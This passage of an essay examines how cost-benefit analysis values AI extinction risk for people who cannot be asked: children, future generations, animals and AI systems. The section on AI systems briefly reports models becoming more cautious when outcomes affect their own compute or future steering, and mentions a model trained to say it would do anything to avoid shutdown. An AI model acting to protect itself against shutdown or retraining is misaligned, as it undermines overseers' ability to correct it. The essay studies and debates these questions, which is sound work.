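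Shulman and Thornley describe what such a policy might involve. A government could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that carry even a very small risk of extinction. It could build underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. Strict limits on technology might also leave people without cures for their diseases. Shulman and Thornley expect any government that tried this to lose most citizens' support, and they think it would be wrong to impose such a policy on people who reject it.

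The prediction is surely right about an 84% budget, but less obviously right about a smaller one. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey wanted 11% of global income to go to reducing extinction risks, although respondents were not being asked to pay for it. The moral point is also open to the objection that future people have no votes, so a policy that helps them at the expense of the living will tend to lose elections whether or not it is just, and majorities have often voted to keep benefits that someone else paid for.

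Shulman and Thornley argue that future people would lose little if governments followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures against extinction also save people alive today at a reasonable cost. Further measures reduce the risk by less, partly because they overlap with earlier ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus escapes and a 10% chance that it then destroys humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of escape lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring system has already halved the chance that an escaped virus destroys humanity, the same research lowers the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

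Shulman and Thornley would also let voters pay more for the future if they want to. Cost-benefit analysis can include what people would pay for the sake of their moral commitments, and longtermists are free to persuade them to pay more. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think could fund extensive refuges where a few survivors might restart civilisation.

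This compromise works if the first few billion dollars remove much of the risk, as Shulman and Thornley expect. In Jones's baseline with the units corrected, reducing the risk is much more expensive. A government that counts only the living should spend nothing, while one that counts ten future people for each living person should spend 27% of GDP, which would remove 84% of the removable risk. Voters' $5 a year, spent on AI safety for a decade, would lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 540,000.

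## Can preferences be attributed to people who cannot be asked?

The figures for future people in Jones's model come from the choices of living Americans. To value a life in 2100, an analyst has to assume that the person living it, who cannot be asked, will trade money against risk much as a worker does today.

Economists trust willingness to pay because it reflects the affected person's own judgement. When a welder accepts an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death for $1,000, an economist doesn't have to decide whether he is wise, because the life and the money are both his. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, quotes the economist E. J. Mishan as saying that economists generally accept that "each person knows his own interest best". If an analyst values the life of a two-year-old, or of a woman who will be born in 2090, at $10 million, the figure is the analyst's guess. It may be a good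 one, but it isn't based on the judgement of the person whose life is being valued.

The objection can mean three things. One is that absent people have preferences we can't find out. A man in a coma may have strong views about the surgery he needs, which we could learn if we had a letter he wrote about it last year. Another is that they have no preferences yet. A newborn has no opinion about how much income to give up for a safer world, so there is none to discover. The last is that knowing someone's preferences isn't the same as having her consent. If a man takes his neighbour's car and leaves $5,000 on her doorstep, he has taken it without permission, even if he knows she would gladly have sold it at that price.

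By itself, the point about consent would also rule out using the value of a statistical life (VSL) for adults, who don't consent to it either. A rule based on an average of $10 million also binds people who would have asked for $30 million, and governments routinely make such rules. Children and future people differ from adults in that none of them contributed to the average.

### Broome's sealed box

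John Broome, a philosopher who has written about the value of life for almost 50 years, thinks that even the answers of living adults lose their authority when a project will kill someone. His argument starts from the compensation test, which he accepts only if the winners actually pay:

1. The value of a loss is the smallest sum that would fully compensate the person who suffers it.
2. No sum can compensate someone for her own immediate death, because she can't spend it. (Broome sets bequests aside.)
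3. A project that will kill someone therefore has an infinite cost, and the test can't approve it.
4. Economists avoid this result by pricing the risk instead. Before the project starts, nobody knows who will die, so everyone accepts a modest sum for a small chance of death.

Broome calls the last step illegitimate. Suppose a government wants to close the only clinic that treats a rare, fatal disease, and a computer has already identified the people who have it and sealed their names in a box. If the clinic closes, the same people will die whether or not officials open the box. But if officials open it, the people on the list will refuse any offer and the plan will fail the test, whereas if the box stays shut, everyone will accept a little money for the small chance of being on the list, and the plan may pass.

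In another of Broome's examples, people can't tell a 1-in-10-million chance from no chance. The government of a country of 50 million could then kill five people at random and record no cost. Broome says such a government seems to be "playing a trick on people's ignorance", since it knows that someone will die and that no payment would satisfy that person.

Broome doesn't conclude that every such project is wrong. No number of roses would make up for a serious loss, but that only shows that roses are a poor measure of loss. He thinks money is also a poor measure of life and death, and that cost-benefit analysis therefore can't judge any policy that causes deaths.

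Several economists published replies, including Buchanan and Faith in *Trying again to value a life* (1979). A later reply, *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Hammitt and Treich, 2007), uses an example with two people. In a version with invented numbers, each person has $900,000, no heirs and no other risk of dying this year, and values money in proportion to its amount. A project would pay each of them $105,000 and expose them to an average 10% risk of death.

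| What the two people know | Average compensation they need | Does the project pass? | Average expected wealth with the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each has a 10% risk | $100,000 | Yes | $904,500 |
| One has a 20% risk and the other has none | $112,500 | No | $904,500 |

Expected wealth, which counts only money that someone is alive to spend, is higher than $900,000 in both cases, so the project is good for the pair on average whatever they know. But the person with a 20% risk needs $225,000 in compensation, more than twice what she would need for a 10% risk, because money is worth less to her as her risk rises (the "dead anyway" effect). *How to value a person's life* compares this to using a measuring rod that keeps changing length. Broome is right that learning who is in danger shouldn't change the decision. In this example, though, the compensation people request gives the correct answer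 only when they don't know who is in danger.

Linnerooth (1982), in *Murdering Statistical Lives . . . ?*, reaches the compromise that it is legitimate to price deaths in advance if the risks are small but not if they are large. Broome himself later argued that valuing a small risk to many people does imply a value for a death. In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* (Broome, 2024), he argues that if the lives in a group are equally valuable, averting a threat that will kill one member at random does exactly as much good as averting a threat to one named member, although he thinks fairness may be a separate reason to save the person in greater danger.

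An AI catastrophe doesn't fit the sealed-box example well. Wolff, in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, distinguishes a steady stream of separate deaths, such as those on the roads, from a disaster that kills many people at once. For extinction, the box would contain one word, "everyone" or "nobody". At Jones's baseline risk of 1%, the word would be "nobody" 99 times out of 100, and the government would know no more than the public about which word was inside. The charge of trickery would be fair, however, if a laboratory had alarming test results and relied on the low price that people set without seeing them.

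### When the victim is not yet born

The economists' defence works for adults because they can be paid before they take the risk. The welder gets his $1,000 whether or not he dies. But if a laboratory releases a system in 2030 that goes wrong in 2045 and kills a ten-year-old girl, she could not have named a price or received one, because she had not been born when the system was released. A defender of the release can still say that it gave children like her better lives on average. That may be true, but it is a claim about their welfare rather than their choices.

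Nobody in 2030 could have named a child who will be ten in 2045, and the release may even have affected which children were born. Still, some child will be ten in 2045, and she will have as much reason to refuse as the people in Broome's box.

If AI kills everyone, the people who would have been born later will never exist. No discovery about preferences could settle whether their absence is a loss, so the problem isn't that we don't know what they would say.

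### Compensation that never arrives

The compensation test becomes harder to defend when the losers live much later than the winners. Suppose that faster AI development is worth $1 trillion to people today and does $10 trillion of damage to people a century from now. At 3% a year after inflation, $520 billion invested today would grow to $10 trillion. The winners could compensate the losers in full and keep $480 billion, so faster development passes the test. But the test doesn't require the winners to set up such a fund, and if they did, every government for the next hundred years would have to leave the money in it.

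Broome argues that compensation does not justify a change if nobody pays it. He imagines Dives, a rich man whose view is slightly spoiled by the hovel of Lazarus, a poor man living at his gate. Dives would pay a lot to have the hovel moved to a worse neighbourhood, and Lazarus would accept the money. Moving Lazarus without paying him passes the compensation test, yet it harms him badly for the sake of a slightly nicer view. The stricter version of the test, in which the losers must also be unable to pay the winners to forgo the change, gives the same result. In 1955 Terence Gorman showed that this version can also give inconsistent rankings, placing one state of the economy above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

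A better defence, described by Adler (2025) in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, is that if a policy's gains in money exceed its losses, a government could combine it with tax changes that leave everyone better off. This is plausible for people who pay taxes at the same time. A government can also pass some wealth to later generations by paying down its debt or building things that last. After extinction, however, nobody would be left to receive the $10 trillion or any other sum.

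Willingness to pay also requires an income. A baby has none, and the income of a woman in 2100 depends partly on the decision that her willingness to pay is supposed to guide. By Jones's formula for satisfaction, a person who consumes twice as much as a typical American does today has a VSL of about $43 million, and a person who consumes half as much has one of about $2 million. An analyst who expects AI to double people's consumption from that level would therefore value protecting each of them about 20 times as highly as one who expects AI to halve it.

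Broome objects to the same pattern among people alive today. EPA's 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions assumes willingness to pay is proportional to national income, so it counts one Swiss life about the same as 20 Bangladeshi lives.

### Wants that depend on the decision

The way AI develops will also affect what people want. Children who grow up with AI companions may care less about human friends, and people whom AI systems have watched since birth may see little point in privacy. Suppose that people in 2070 would each pay $1,000 a year to keep such systems if we let them spread quickly, but would pay the same amount to keep them out if we made them spread slowly. Each population would approve of the policy that shaped it, so we couldn't choose between the policies even if we knew exactly what each population would say.

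Economists usually leave this problem to others. *Philosophical Origins of the Economic Valuation of Life* describes a principle behind the use of market prices, which is that economists have no professional competence to say how society should mould people's values. That is reasonable for a project like a bridge, which has little effect on what people want, but less reasonable for one that may shape how the next generation grows up.

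The approval of future people would also be poor evidence about risk, because only survivors can give it. If humanity accepts a 10% chance of extinction in return for great wealth and survives, everyone alive in 2100 may be glad it took the gamble. Their approval wouldn't show that the choice was wise, since they would be just as glad if the risk had been 50%.

### What they would have agreed to

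Surgeons operate on unconscious patients because they assume the patients would agree. We could treat children and future people the same way and ask what they would accept if they could choose. To keep the answer fair, we might imagine that they choose a safety budget without knowing whether they will be two or 80 years old, rich or poor. Hammitt and Treich mention that John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser used this kind of thought experiment to work out the best level of public spending on safety.

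The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is not a contract. When a patient cannot be asked, the surgeon's real reason to operate is that surgery is good for the patient, and imagining the patient's consent adds little. Hypothetical consent can therefore help us guess what someone would want, but it doesn't replace actual permission.

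We also have to decide when the imagined person gives her answer. Suppose that delaying AI by two years would cut every child's chance of an early death from 3% to 2%. Before anyone knows what will happen, every child has reason to agree to the delay. But a girl who dies in the second year, of a disease that AI would have cured, could object that the delay killed her. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* describes how philosophers disagree about which viewpoint matters. If we judge by people's prospects, it can matter morally whether anyone knows who will be harmed, as with Broome's box, while judging by outcomes gives implausible answers about risks that a whole society runs.

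Hypothetical consent works best for young children and for people who will exist whatever anyone decides. It doesn't work for people whose existence depends on the decision, because imagining their choice already assumes that they exist. It also doesn't work for animals, because a hen that could evaluate a safety budget would be too unlike a real hen for its choice to be good evidence of what real hens prefer.

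### Life and health as a common measure

Even knowing little about a girl born in 2090, we can say that she will probably want to stay alive and healthy, since she has to survive to pursue whatever life she chooses. Broome suggests treating a year of healthy life as equally valuable for everyone, and adjusting the weight of each person's money to match. He accepts that this is only approximately right, since some healthy years go better than others.

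Counting years of life changes whose safety matters most. Adler simulated an American population aged 20 to 60 and considered policies that cut the average risk of death by 1 in 100,000, with everyone paying the same amount. The table shows the most each person could pay before the policy stopped being worthwhile.

| How the analyst values the lower risk | If it protects the youngest | If it protects the oldest |
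|---|---|---|
| Each person's own willingness to pay | $55 | $64 |
| The same value for every life | $96 | $96 |
| The same value for every expected year of life | $145 | $56 |

If we value protection by people's own willingness to pay, protecting the youngest adults is worth slightly less than protecting the oldest. If we count every year of life equally, protecting the youngest is worth more than twice as much. The average year of life in Adler's simulation is worth about $248,000, close to Jones's $250,000. At that value, sparing a two-year-old with 77 years ahead of her a 1% risk of death is worth about $190,000, if we don't discount the later years. At the usual value of a statistical life (VSL), it is worth $100,000.

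But the $250,000 is what adults would pay for a year of their own lives. We can be confident that the girl born in 2090 will want to live, but we can't be confident how much wealth or AI progress she would give up to be safer. This approach therefore works for children and future people mainly when the choice is between one threat to their lives and another. For people who might never exist, we can use it to estimate how many healthy years they would have, but not to decide whether failing to create those years is a loss. Animals need health too, but there is no agreed way to compare a hen's healthy year with a person's.

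### Well-being without preferences

Perhaps what matters is people's welfare, not their preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that preferences are evidence of what is good for someone but don't make it good. They are useful evidence when the person is well informed and choosing for her own benefit. On this view, a newborn's lack of preferences leaves the analyst with one less source of information, but the newborn still has a welfare to protect. For example, she can be in pain without having an opinion about it.

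Adler would add up people's well-being directly instead of measuring it by what they would pay. If half of people earn $10,000 and half earn $100,000, sharing the money equally would give everyone $55,000. Measured in money, total well-being would stay the same, though most people would call the change an improvement. Adler's general approach allows well-being to consist of pleasure, satisfied preferences or something else. But his own calculations use preferences, so they don't show what results the approach would give without them.

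Accounts of well-being can differ on whether the kind of life that AI might create is good. A man in 2100 might have no friends and spend every day enjoying entertainment that an AI makes for him. His life is going well if well-being is pleasure, but badly if it includes friendship and achievement, even if he wouldn't change anything. On most accounts, killing him would still usually harm him, so these accounts are more useful for valuing his survival than for deciding what kind of world he should live in.

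This answer works well for children. An account based on pleasure and pain also covers animals, and AI systems if they have feelings, though Adler considers only humans. The answer doesn't settle the case of people who may never exist. Adler's main analysis assumes that the same people exist whatever the government does, and he treats changes in population separately.

Abandoning preferences as the standard means that someone else has to decide what is good for people. This is a serious objection for adults who can speak for themselves, but a much weaker one for infants, because somebody always has to decide for them.

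### Rights that need no stated preference

If a man hides a bomb under a school with a timer set for 12 years, he wrongs the six-year-old it kills, even though she wasn't born when he set it. We can say this without knowing what she would have paid to avoid it. If a right protects a person's interests, infants can have rights, and future people will have them once they exist. This is less clear if a right is a power to hold others to a duty or release them from it, because an infant can't use such a power.

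Rights offer little protection to people who never exist, because nobody's rights are violated. Animals may have rights against being killed or made to suffer, and AI systems might too.

A laboratory also differs from the bomber because it will probably kill nobody. If everyone had a right not to face any risk at all, nobody could drive a car. Some level of risk must violate the right, but the right itself doesn't determine whether that level is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Rights can therefore explain why a laboratory owes protection to people who have never asked for it, but not how much a government should spend on it.

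### Would they rather have AI sooner?

Supporters of faster AI can also claim to know what absent people want. People in 2060 may be very glad to have new cures and higher incomes. A company could announce that 8 billion of them would each pay $10,000 to have those benefits earlier, for a total of $80 trillion, and nobody could prove it wrong. The case for counting health also applies to medical AI, because a delay might kill a three-year-old who has a fatal disease and can't answer a survey.

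Most future people would lose much less than she would from a short delay. Someone born in 2060 can take the same medicine whether researchers discovered it in 2040 or 2045. The delay would affect their income more. Suppose advanced AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year in 2035, but a government delays it until 2040. In 2060 people would consume 31% less than without the delay, but still more than seven times as much as in 2035. By Jones's formula, this loss makes a year of life in 2060 only 0.6% less valuable. People who grow up with rapid growth might care more about the lost income than the formula suggests, since it reflects the preferences of people alive today.

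The people with the most to lose from a short delay in AI are mostly old or ill, and many of them can state their preferences. A permanent ban would also leave every later generation without the cures advanced AI could bring. Concern for people who can't be asked therefore supports a delay of a few years if it makes AI much safer, but counts against giving up advanced AI forever.

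## Who can stand in for those who cannot be asked?

An analyst who wants to count the interests of a child, a hen or a woman born in 2090 has to get a number from someone else, even if nobody has the moral authority to answer for them. A proxy valuation is a value that one party gives on behalf of another who cannot give it. Parents, voters and officials can all provide one, but their valuations measure different things, so the choice of proxy can change the result.

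### Parents

Parents are the natural proxy for children. They know their children well, usually want them to flourish, and already make safety decisions for them, such as which car seat to buy. *Valuing Children's Fatality Risk Reductions* (Robinson, Raich and Hammitt, 2019) collects studies that used the same method to value the same kind of risk to children and adults. Reducing a child's risk was valued at 0.6 to 2.9 times as much as reducing an adult's, and most of the estimates were above 1.5. The working-paper version, whose figures differ slightly, gives the ratio for each study.

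| What the researchers studied | Where and when | Child's value ÷ adult's value |
|---|---|---|
| Survey on lung disease, cancer and road accidents | Milan, 2008 | 1.2 |
| Survey on skin cancer | Mississippi, 2002 | 1.6 or 2.9, with or without an adjustment for the delay before cancer appears |
| Survey on food safety and car crashes | United States, 2007 | 1.8 |
| Survey on food safety | France, 2012 | 3.0 |
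| Purchases of bicycle helmets | United States, 1994–97 | 0.7 |
| Purchases of cars | United States, 1995–97 | 1.0 |

In the national American survey, James Hammitt and Kevin Haninger asked members of a representative internet panel what they would pay to lower the risk of a fatal disease from pesticides on food, or of a fatal car crash. The answers imply a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $6 million to $10 million for an adult and $12 million to $15 million for a child. The amounts people would pay also rose almost in proportion to the risk reduction, which happened in only two of the surveys that Robinson and colleagues reviewed.

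The purchases suggest the opposite, but they are weak evidence. The helmet study assumes that every helmet lasts four years. If children's helmets last two years and adults' last eight, parents are paying more per year to protect their children than themselves, which implies that they value the child's life more. The surveys are weak for a different reason, because nobody had to pay and a father may not want to tell a researcher that his daughter's life is worth no more than his own.

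The choice between these ratios has a modest effect on the estimated value of AI safety spending. Children are a little over a fifth of the US population, so doubling the value assigned to them raises the total by about a fifth. In Jones's baseline with the units corrected, this would raise the return on the first dollar of safety spending from 42 cents to 51 cents.

Parents pay for a child's safety from the household's budget. A mother who spends $1,000 on a safer car has $1,000 less to spend on her son or leave to him, so she is partly trading his safety against his own future income. That may be as close as anyone can get to the choice he would make. But relying on the household's budget also gives a child with poor parents a low value. A few researchers have asked children themselves, although children rarely control any money.

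A father who would pay twice as much for his daughter's safety as for his own isn't offering the same for a stranger's daughter in 2090. But that girl's parents will probably feel as he does, so the surveys give some idea of what they would pay for her safety, though not of whether it matters if she exists at all.

Concern for one's own descendants also fades with each generation. If each parent gives her child's welfare 80% of the weight she gives her own, a great-grandchild's welfare gets 51% and a tenth-generation descendant's gets 11%. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) tested whether parental feeling could be extended to the future. They randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read either a factual report on climate change or an AI-generated letter written as if from an unnamed future person or from their own future child. Both letters increased concern for future generations,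 but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity.

### Counting concern twice

Many people would pay to protect others. The economists Theodore Bergstrom and Michael Jones-Lee showed that it can be a mistake to add that amount to what the others would pay for themselves.

Suppose a safety programme protects two adults, Ann and Ben, and costs each of them $120 in tax. Each would pay $100 for their own protection. They also care about each other half as much as they care about themselves, so if a researcher asks what the other's safety is worth to them, each says $50. An analyst adds up $300 of benefits and approves the programme, which costs $240. Whether the analyst is right to approve it depends on what Ann cares about.

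| What Ann cares about | Her safety | Ben's safety | Her tax | Ben's tax | Total for Ann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only herself | +$100 | – | −$120 | – | −$20 |
| Ben's welfare as he sees it | +$100 | +$50 | −$120 | −$60 | −$30 |
| Ben's safety, but not his money | +$100 | +$50 | −$120 | – | +$30 |

Ben is paying $120 in tax for something he values at $100. If Ann cares about his welfare as he sees it, she should dislike the programme even more than a selfish person would. The analyst counted her pleasure at his safety but ignored her regret about his tax. If Ann cares only that Ben stays alive, his tax doesn't bother her. When both of them feel this way, each is $30 better off, and the analyst was right to add the $50 that each places on the other's safety. Robinson and colleagues write that the two kinds of concern are very difficult to tell apart, so analysts usually leave both out.

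Now suppose Ben is a baby and Ann pays the whole cost of a smaller programme, $120, that gives both of them the same protection. She values her own protection at $100 and Ben's at $50, so she gains $30. Because Ben pays no tax, her gain is the same whether she cares about his whole welfare or only about his safety. An analyst who counted only her own $100 would reject a programme that makes them both better off. However, an analyst who uses Ann's $50 to estimate what Ben's safety is worth to him shouldn't also give him an adult's VSL.

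Future people are like the baby unless they bear some of the cost. A government might borrow to pay for AI safety, or it might delay AI and thereby lower people's incomes in 2060. A voter who cares about those people's whole welfare would want to subtract these costs, but a survey about their safety alone would miss the costs.

### Giving the future a seat at the table

A government could appoint someone to argue for later generations instead of measuring how much people care about them. Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tried this with 180 students at a Japanese university, who played in groups of three arranged in chains of five groups. The first group could take 3,600 yen, which cut both of the next group's options by 900 yen, or take 2,700 yen and leave the next group's options unchanged. Each later group made the same kind of choice from whatever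 its predecessors had left.

In seven of the 12 chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the groups that would follow, although she was paid the same as the others. These groups chose the sustainable option 21 of 35 times (60%), while groups without such a member chose it 7 of 25 times (28%). The role also seemed to influence the other two members. By the end of the discussion, 54% of them favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in groups without a negotiator for future groups.

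A questionnaire after the game classified some players as prosocial, meaning that they tended to care about other people's outcomes. Among groups with at least one member who wasn't prosocial, 13 of the 21 with a future representative chose the sustainable option, while none of the nine without one did. The role made little difference when all three members were prosocial.

This evidence is weaker than 60 independent groups would provide, because each group could see what the earlier groups in its chain had chosen. If whole chains are compared instead, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 3% of the time. Kamijo and colleagues also worry that students may have done what they thought the professors wanted, and that players in the waiting room could see the people who would play after them.

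Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) adapted the game for single players and found that taking the next generation's point of view helped. But in a field experiment in Bangladesh, a future representative had no effect among city dwellers. *When money is not enough* (2026) reports two experiments with more than 1,000 participants each. Knowing that a later generation would be affected made groups more likely to preserve a shared resource. Moderate payments alone did not, and the two together worked best.

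In all these games, unlike in real policy, everyone knows what the next group wants, which is more yen. A representative of people in 2060 would first have to estimate how much income they would give up for a safer world, and the experiments don't show that she would get it right.

### Letting the majority decide

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) changed the decision rule rather than giving anyone a special role. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

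When players decided separately, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet in the 18 games that continued to a second group, only 4 pools survived the first group, and none lasted to a fourth. In other games, players voted on how much to take and everyone received the median vote. All 20 of those pools survived to the end.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. If 68% of people take a fair 10 units and the rest take 20, the pool survives only if all five members of a group are fair, which has about a 15% chance of happening. Under the median rule only three of the five have to be fair, which raises the chance to about 81%. Voting also encouraged fairness, presumably because people no longer feared that someone else would empty the pool. The share of fair players rose to 88%, which makes the chance of survival almost 99%.

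When Hauser and colleagues let two of the five players ignore the vote, sustainability fell sharply. In simulations based on the players' choices, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three. An AI safety agreement that covered only some laboratories could fail for the same reason.

FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the experiment, and it succeeded. That attempt was one of 21 replications in a larger project. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) reports that 8 of the 21 failed and that the effects were on average about half as large as in the original studies.

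Voting reflects the goodwill of the people present. It protected later players in the game because most voters already wanted to protect them. If most had been selfish, voting would have emptied the pool just as reliably.

### An impartial observer

People who choose a policy without knowing who they will be cannot favour themselves. In the economist John Harsanyi's version of this thought experiment, published in 1953 and 1955, an observer has an equal chance of becoming anyone in society, with that person's circumstances and tastes. If she maximises her expected welfare, she will choose the policy with the highest average welfare.

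The observer can disagree with every voter. The table uses invented numbers for a delay in AI that lowers the risk of extinction but postpones medical progress.

| Group | Share of population | Years of life gained from lower risk | Years of life lost to delay | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 25% | 0.70 | 0.05 | +0.65 |
| Younger adults | 50% | 0.40 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Older adults | 25% | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

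Everyone old enough to vote loses from the delay, so a selfish electorate would reject it unanimously. The observer would accept it because the average person gains about two weeks of life.

The observer's answer depends on assumptions that critics have challenged. John Rawls thought that someone choosing under such uncertainty should protect the people who would end up worst off instead of gambling on the average. Amartya Sen questioned whether the numbers that describe how people choose between gambles also measure how well their lives go. The observer also has to compare one person's gain with another's loss, which is fairly easy for years of life but much harder for privacy or friendship.

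The method is least helpful on extinction. An observer who is certain to be somebody cares about average welfare, so a world of 100 billion happy lives is as good to her as a world of a trillion equally happy ones. If she might also be nobody, with a welfare of zero, the larger world is ten times as good. The method can't settle whether to include the chance of being nobody, because that is the original dispute about whether never existing is a loss.

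### Official trustees

A 2015 Welsh law created the Future Generations Commissioner to represent future generations. The commissioner reviews how public bodies consider the long term and makes recommendations. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless they have a good reason not to, but the commissioner can't veto a decision.

The best-known test was a planned £1.4 billion motorway near Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed it, and in 2019 the Welsh government cancelled it even though a planning inspector had recommended building it. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, cited the cost and the damage to protected wetlands. Howe may have influenced him, but he might have made the same decision without her, and we can't observe what would have happened if Wales had no commissioner.

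A trustee for future generations can also lose the post, and the people the trustee represents cannot vote to protect it. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and did not fill the post again after 2006. Hungary had a similar independent commissioner from 2008 but merged the office into a general ombudsman's in 2012.

A commissioner for future generations can make a government explain its decisions. If officials are ignoring the future altogether, that may be more useful than another estimate of willingness to pay. But a commissioner doesn't provide such an estimate, so officials would still need another way to decide whether to spend $10 billion or $100 billion on AI safety.

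### Animals

A hen cannot state her preferences or vote on them, so the usual method is to estimate what humans would pay on her behalf. If shoppers pay an extra 50 cents a dozen for eggs from hens with more space, and a hen lays 300 eggs a year, her comfort is worth $12.50 a year by this method. That figure reflects shoppers' sympathy and incomes. If shoppers became twice as rich or read an upsetting article, the figure might double even if the hen felt no different.

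Mark Budolfson, Bob Fischer and colleagues propose valuing the animal's welfare directly. Their approach estimates how good or bad a member of a species can feel compared with a human, then multiplies by how much a policy improves its life and for how long. Work that Fischer led at the research group Rethink Priorities put a chicken's capacity for welfare at about a third of a human's, with a very wide range of uncertainty. If more space improves a hen's life by a fifth of that capacity for a year, and a healthy human year is worth $250,000, the calculation is

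1/3 × 1/5 × $250,000 ≈ $16,700

That is more than 1,300 times what the shoppers pay. The direct method at least measures the right thing, but someone has to judge how a hen's worst pain compares with a person's. A small change in that judgement could outweigh everything else in the analysis.

It is unclear whether AI safety spending helps or harms animals overall. An AI that killed all humans might kill most animals too. But people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many after miserable lives, and human extinction would end that. An analyst who gives animal welfare a large weight could therefore find that including it lowers the value of preventing extinction. A survey of what people would pay to protect animals would hide this problem, because it would mostly reflect affection for pets and wildlife.

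### AI systems

Unlike a hen, an AI system can answer a survey, but humans may not want to pay much on its behalf. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that some AI system already had experiences such as pleasure or pain, and the median member of the public gave 5%. For 2100, the figures were 70% and 60%. But even for a system that does have experiences, people supported protection much less than for animals, and about as much as for businesses.

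So it might seem fairer to ask the systems themselves. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models chose more consistently, as if they had a coherent set of values. Newer evidence suggests another explanation for some of this consistency. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens, a made-up currency, or a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, to find the sure amount at which each model stopped choosing the gamble. Older models tended to be cautious and changed their answers when the question's format changed. Newer ones were mostly steadier and close to neutral about risk.

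Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that the newer models are calculating the expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. Consistent answers alone would not show that a model has an attitude to risk. Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four recent models in the full test. Its switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts were presented together or one at a time.

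The researchers also told nine models who the tokens were for. Lower scores mean more caution, and a model that always picks the option with the higher expected value scores about 9.5 because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
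| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Some models distinguish between themselves and others, so the answers aren't just noise. But some were more careful with their own tokens and others with another AI's, and four of the nine showed no meaningful difference between recipients. Several models became more cautious when told that the tokens would determine a recipient's computing power, or how strongly its future answers would be steered toward helpfulness. That caution could reflect a real stake in the outcome, or the models could be imitating how humans in the training data behave when stakes are high. Mikaelson and colleagues don't claim to know which.

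Even a stable answer would be weak evidence of an AI system's preferences, because the company that trains the system can change what it says. The company could train it to say that it welcomes being shut down or that it would do anything to avoid shutdown, and either answer might suit the company commercially. Parents also influence a child's opinions, but they can't rewrite them in a week, and nobody doubts that a child can suffer.

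If AI systems have welfare, shutting them down or altering their goals could harm them. Developers also test models in deceptive scenarios and restrict what they can do, which may harm them too. Other safety measures, such as studying a copy of a network's internal workings without running it, would probably do no harm.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain the cost is. Suppose a laboratory runs a million copies of a model for a year, and there is a 5% chance that the copies have experiences. If each copy has a tenth of a human's capacity for welfare, and the safety measures reduce its welfare by a tenth of that capacity, the expected loss is 500 healthy human years, or $125 million at $250,000 per year. At the researchers' 1%, the loss is $25 million. But if the million copies count as a single being, which no survey of the model could settle, the loss at 5% is only $125.

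A developer could avoid this problem by not building systems that might have experiences. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build them, but only 17% of AI researchers did.

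## What do governments' own rules count?

A civil servant recommending a safety budget can't wait for philosophers to agree on whose interests matter. She uses a manual that sets the value of a life, the discount rate, and whose gains to count. This keeps departments consistent, but people chose those rules, and several have changed since 2023.

### The price of a life

The US Department of Transportation sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the March 2026 update of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The department gets this figure by adjusting its 2012 value of $9.1 million for changes in prices and real incomes. The update includes no range, but scaling up the department's 2021 range in proportion gives about $8 million to $20 million.

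Other US agencies use similar values. The Department of Health and Human Services put the value of a statistical life at $11.4 million for 2020, with a range from $5.3 million to $17.4 million. EPA's standard figure of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars is almost $12 million after inflation. In Jones's baseline, with the units corrected, replacing his $10 million with $14.2 million raises the return on the first dollar of safety spending from 42 cents to 60 cents, still less than the dollar spent.

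British officials often count years of healthy life instead. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one. According to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025), the health department values each QALY at £70,000 when it compares policies. For road safety, officials use the British equivalent of the VSL, the value of a prevented fatality, which is a little over £2 million. That is about a fifth of the American figure, although British incomes are only about a third lower. Part of the gap may arise because the British values come from surveys of the public and the American ones mainly from wages.

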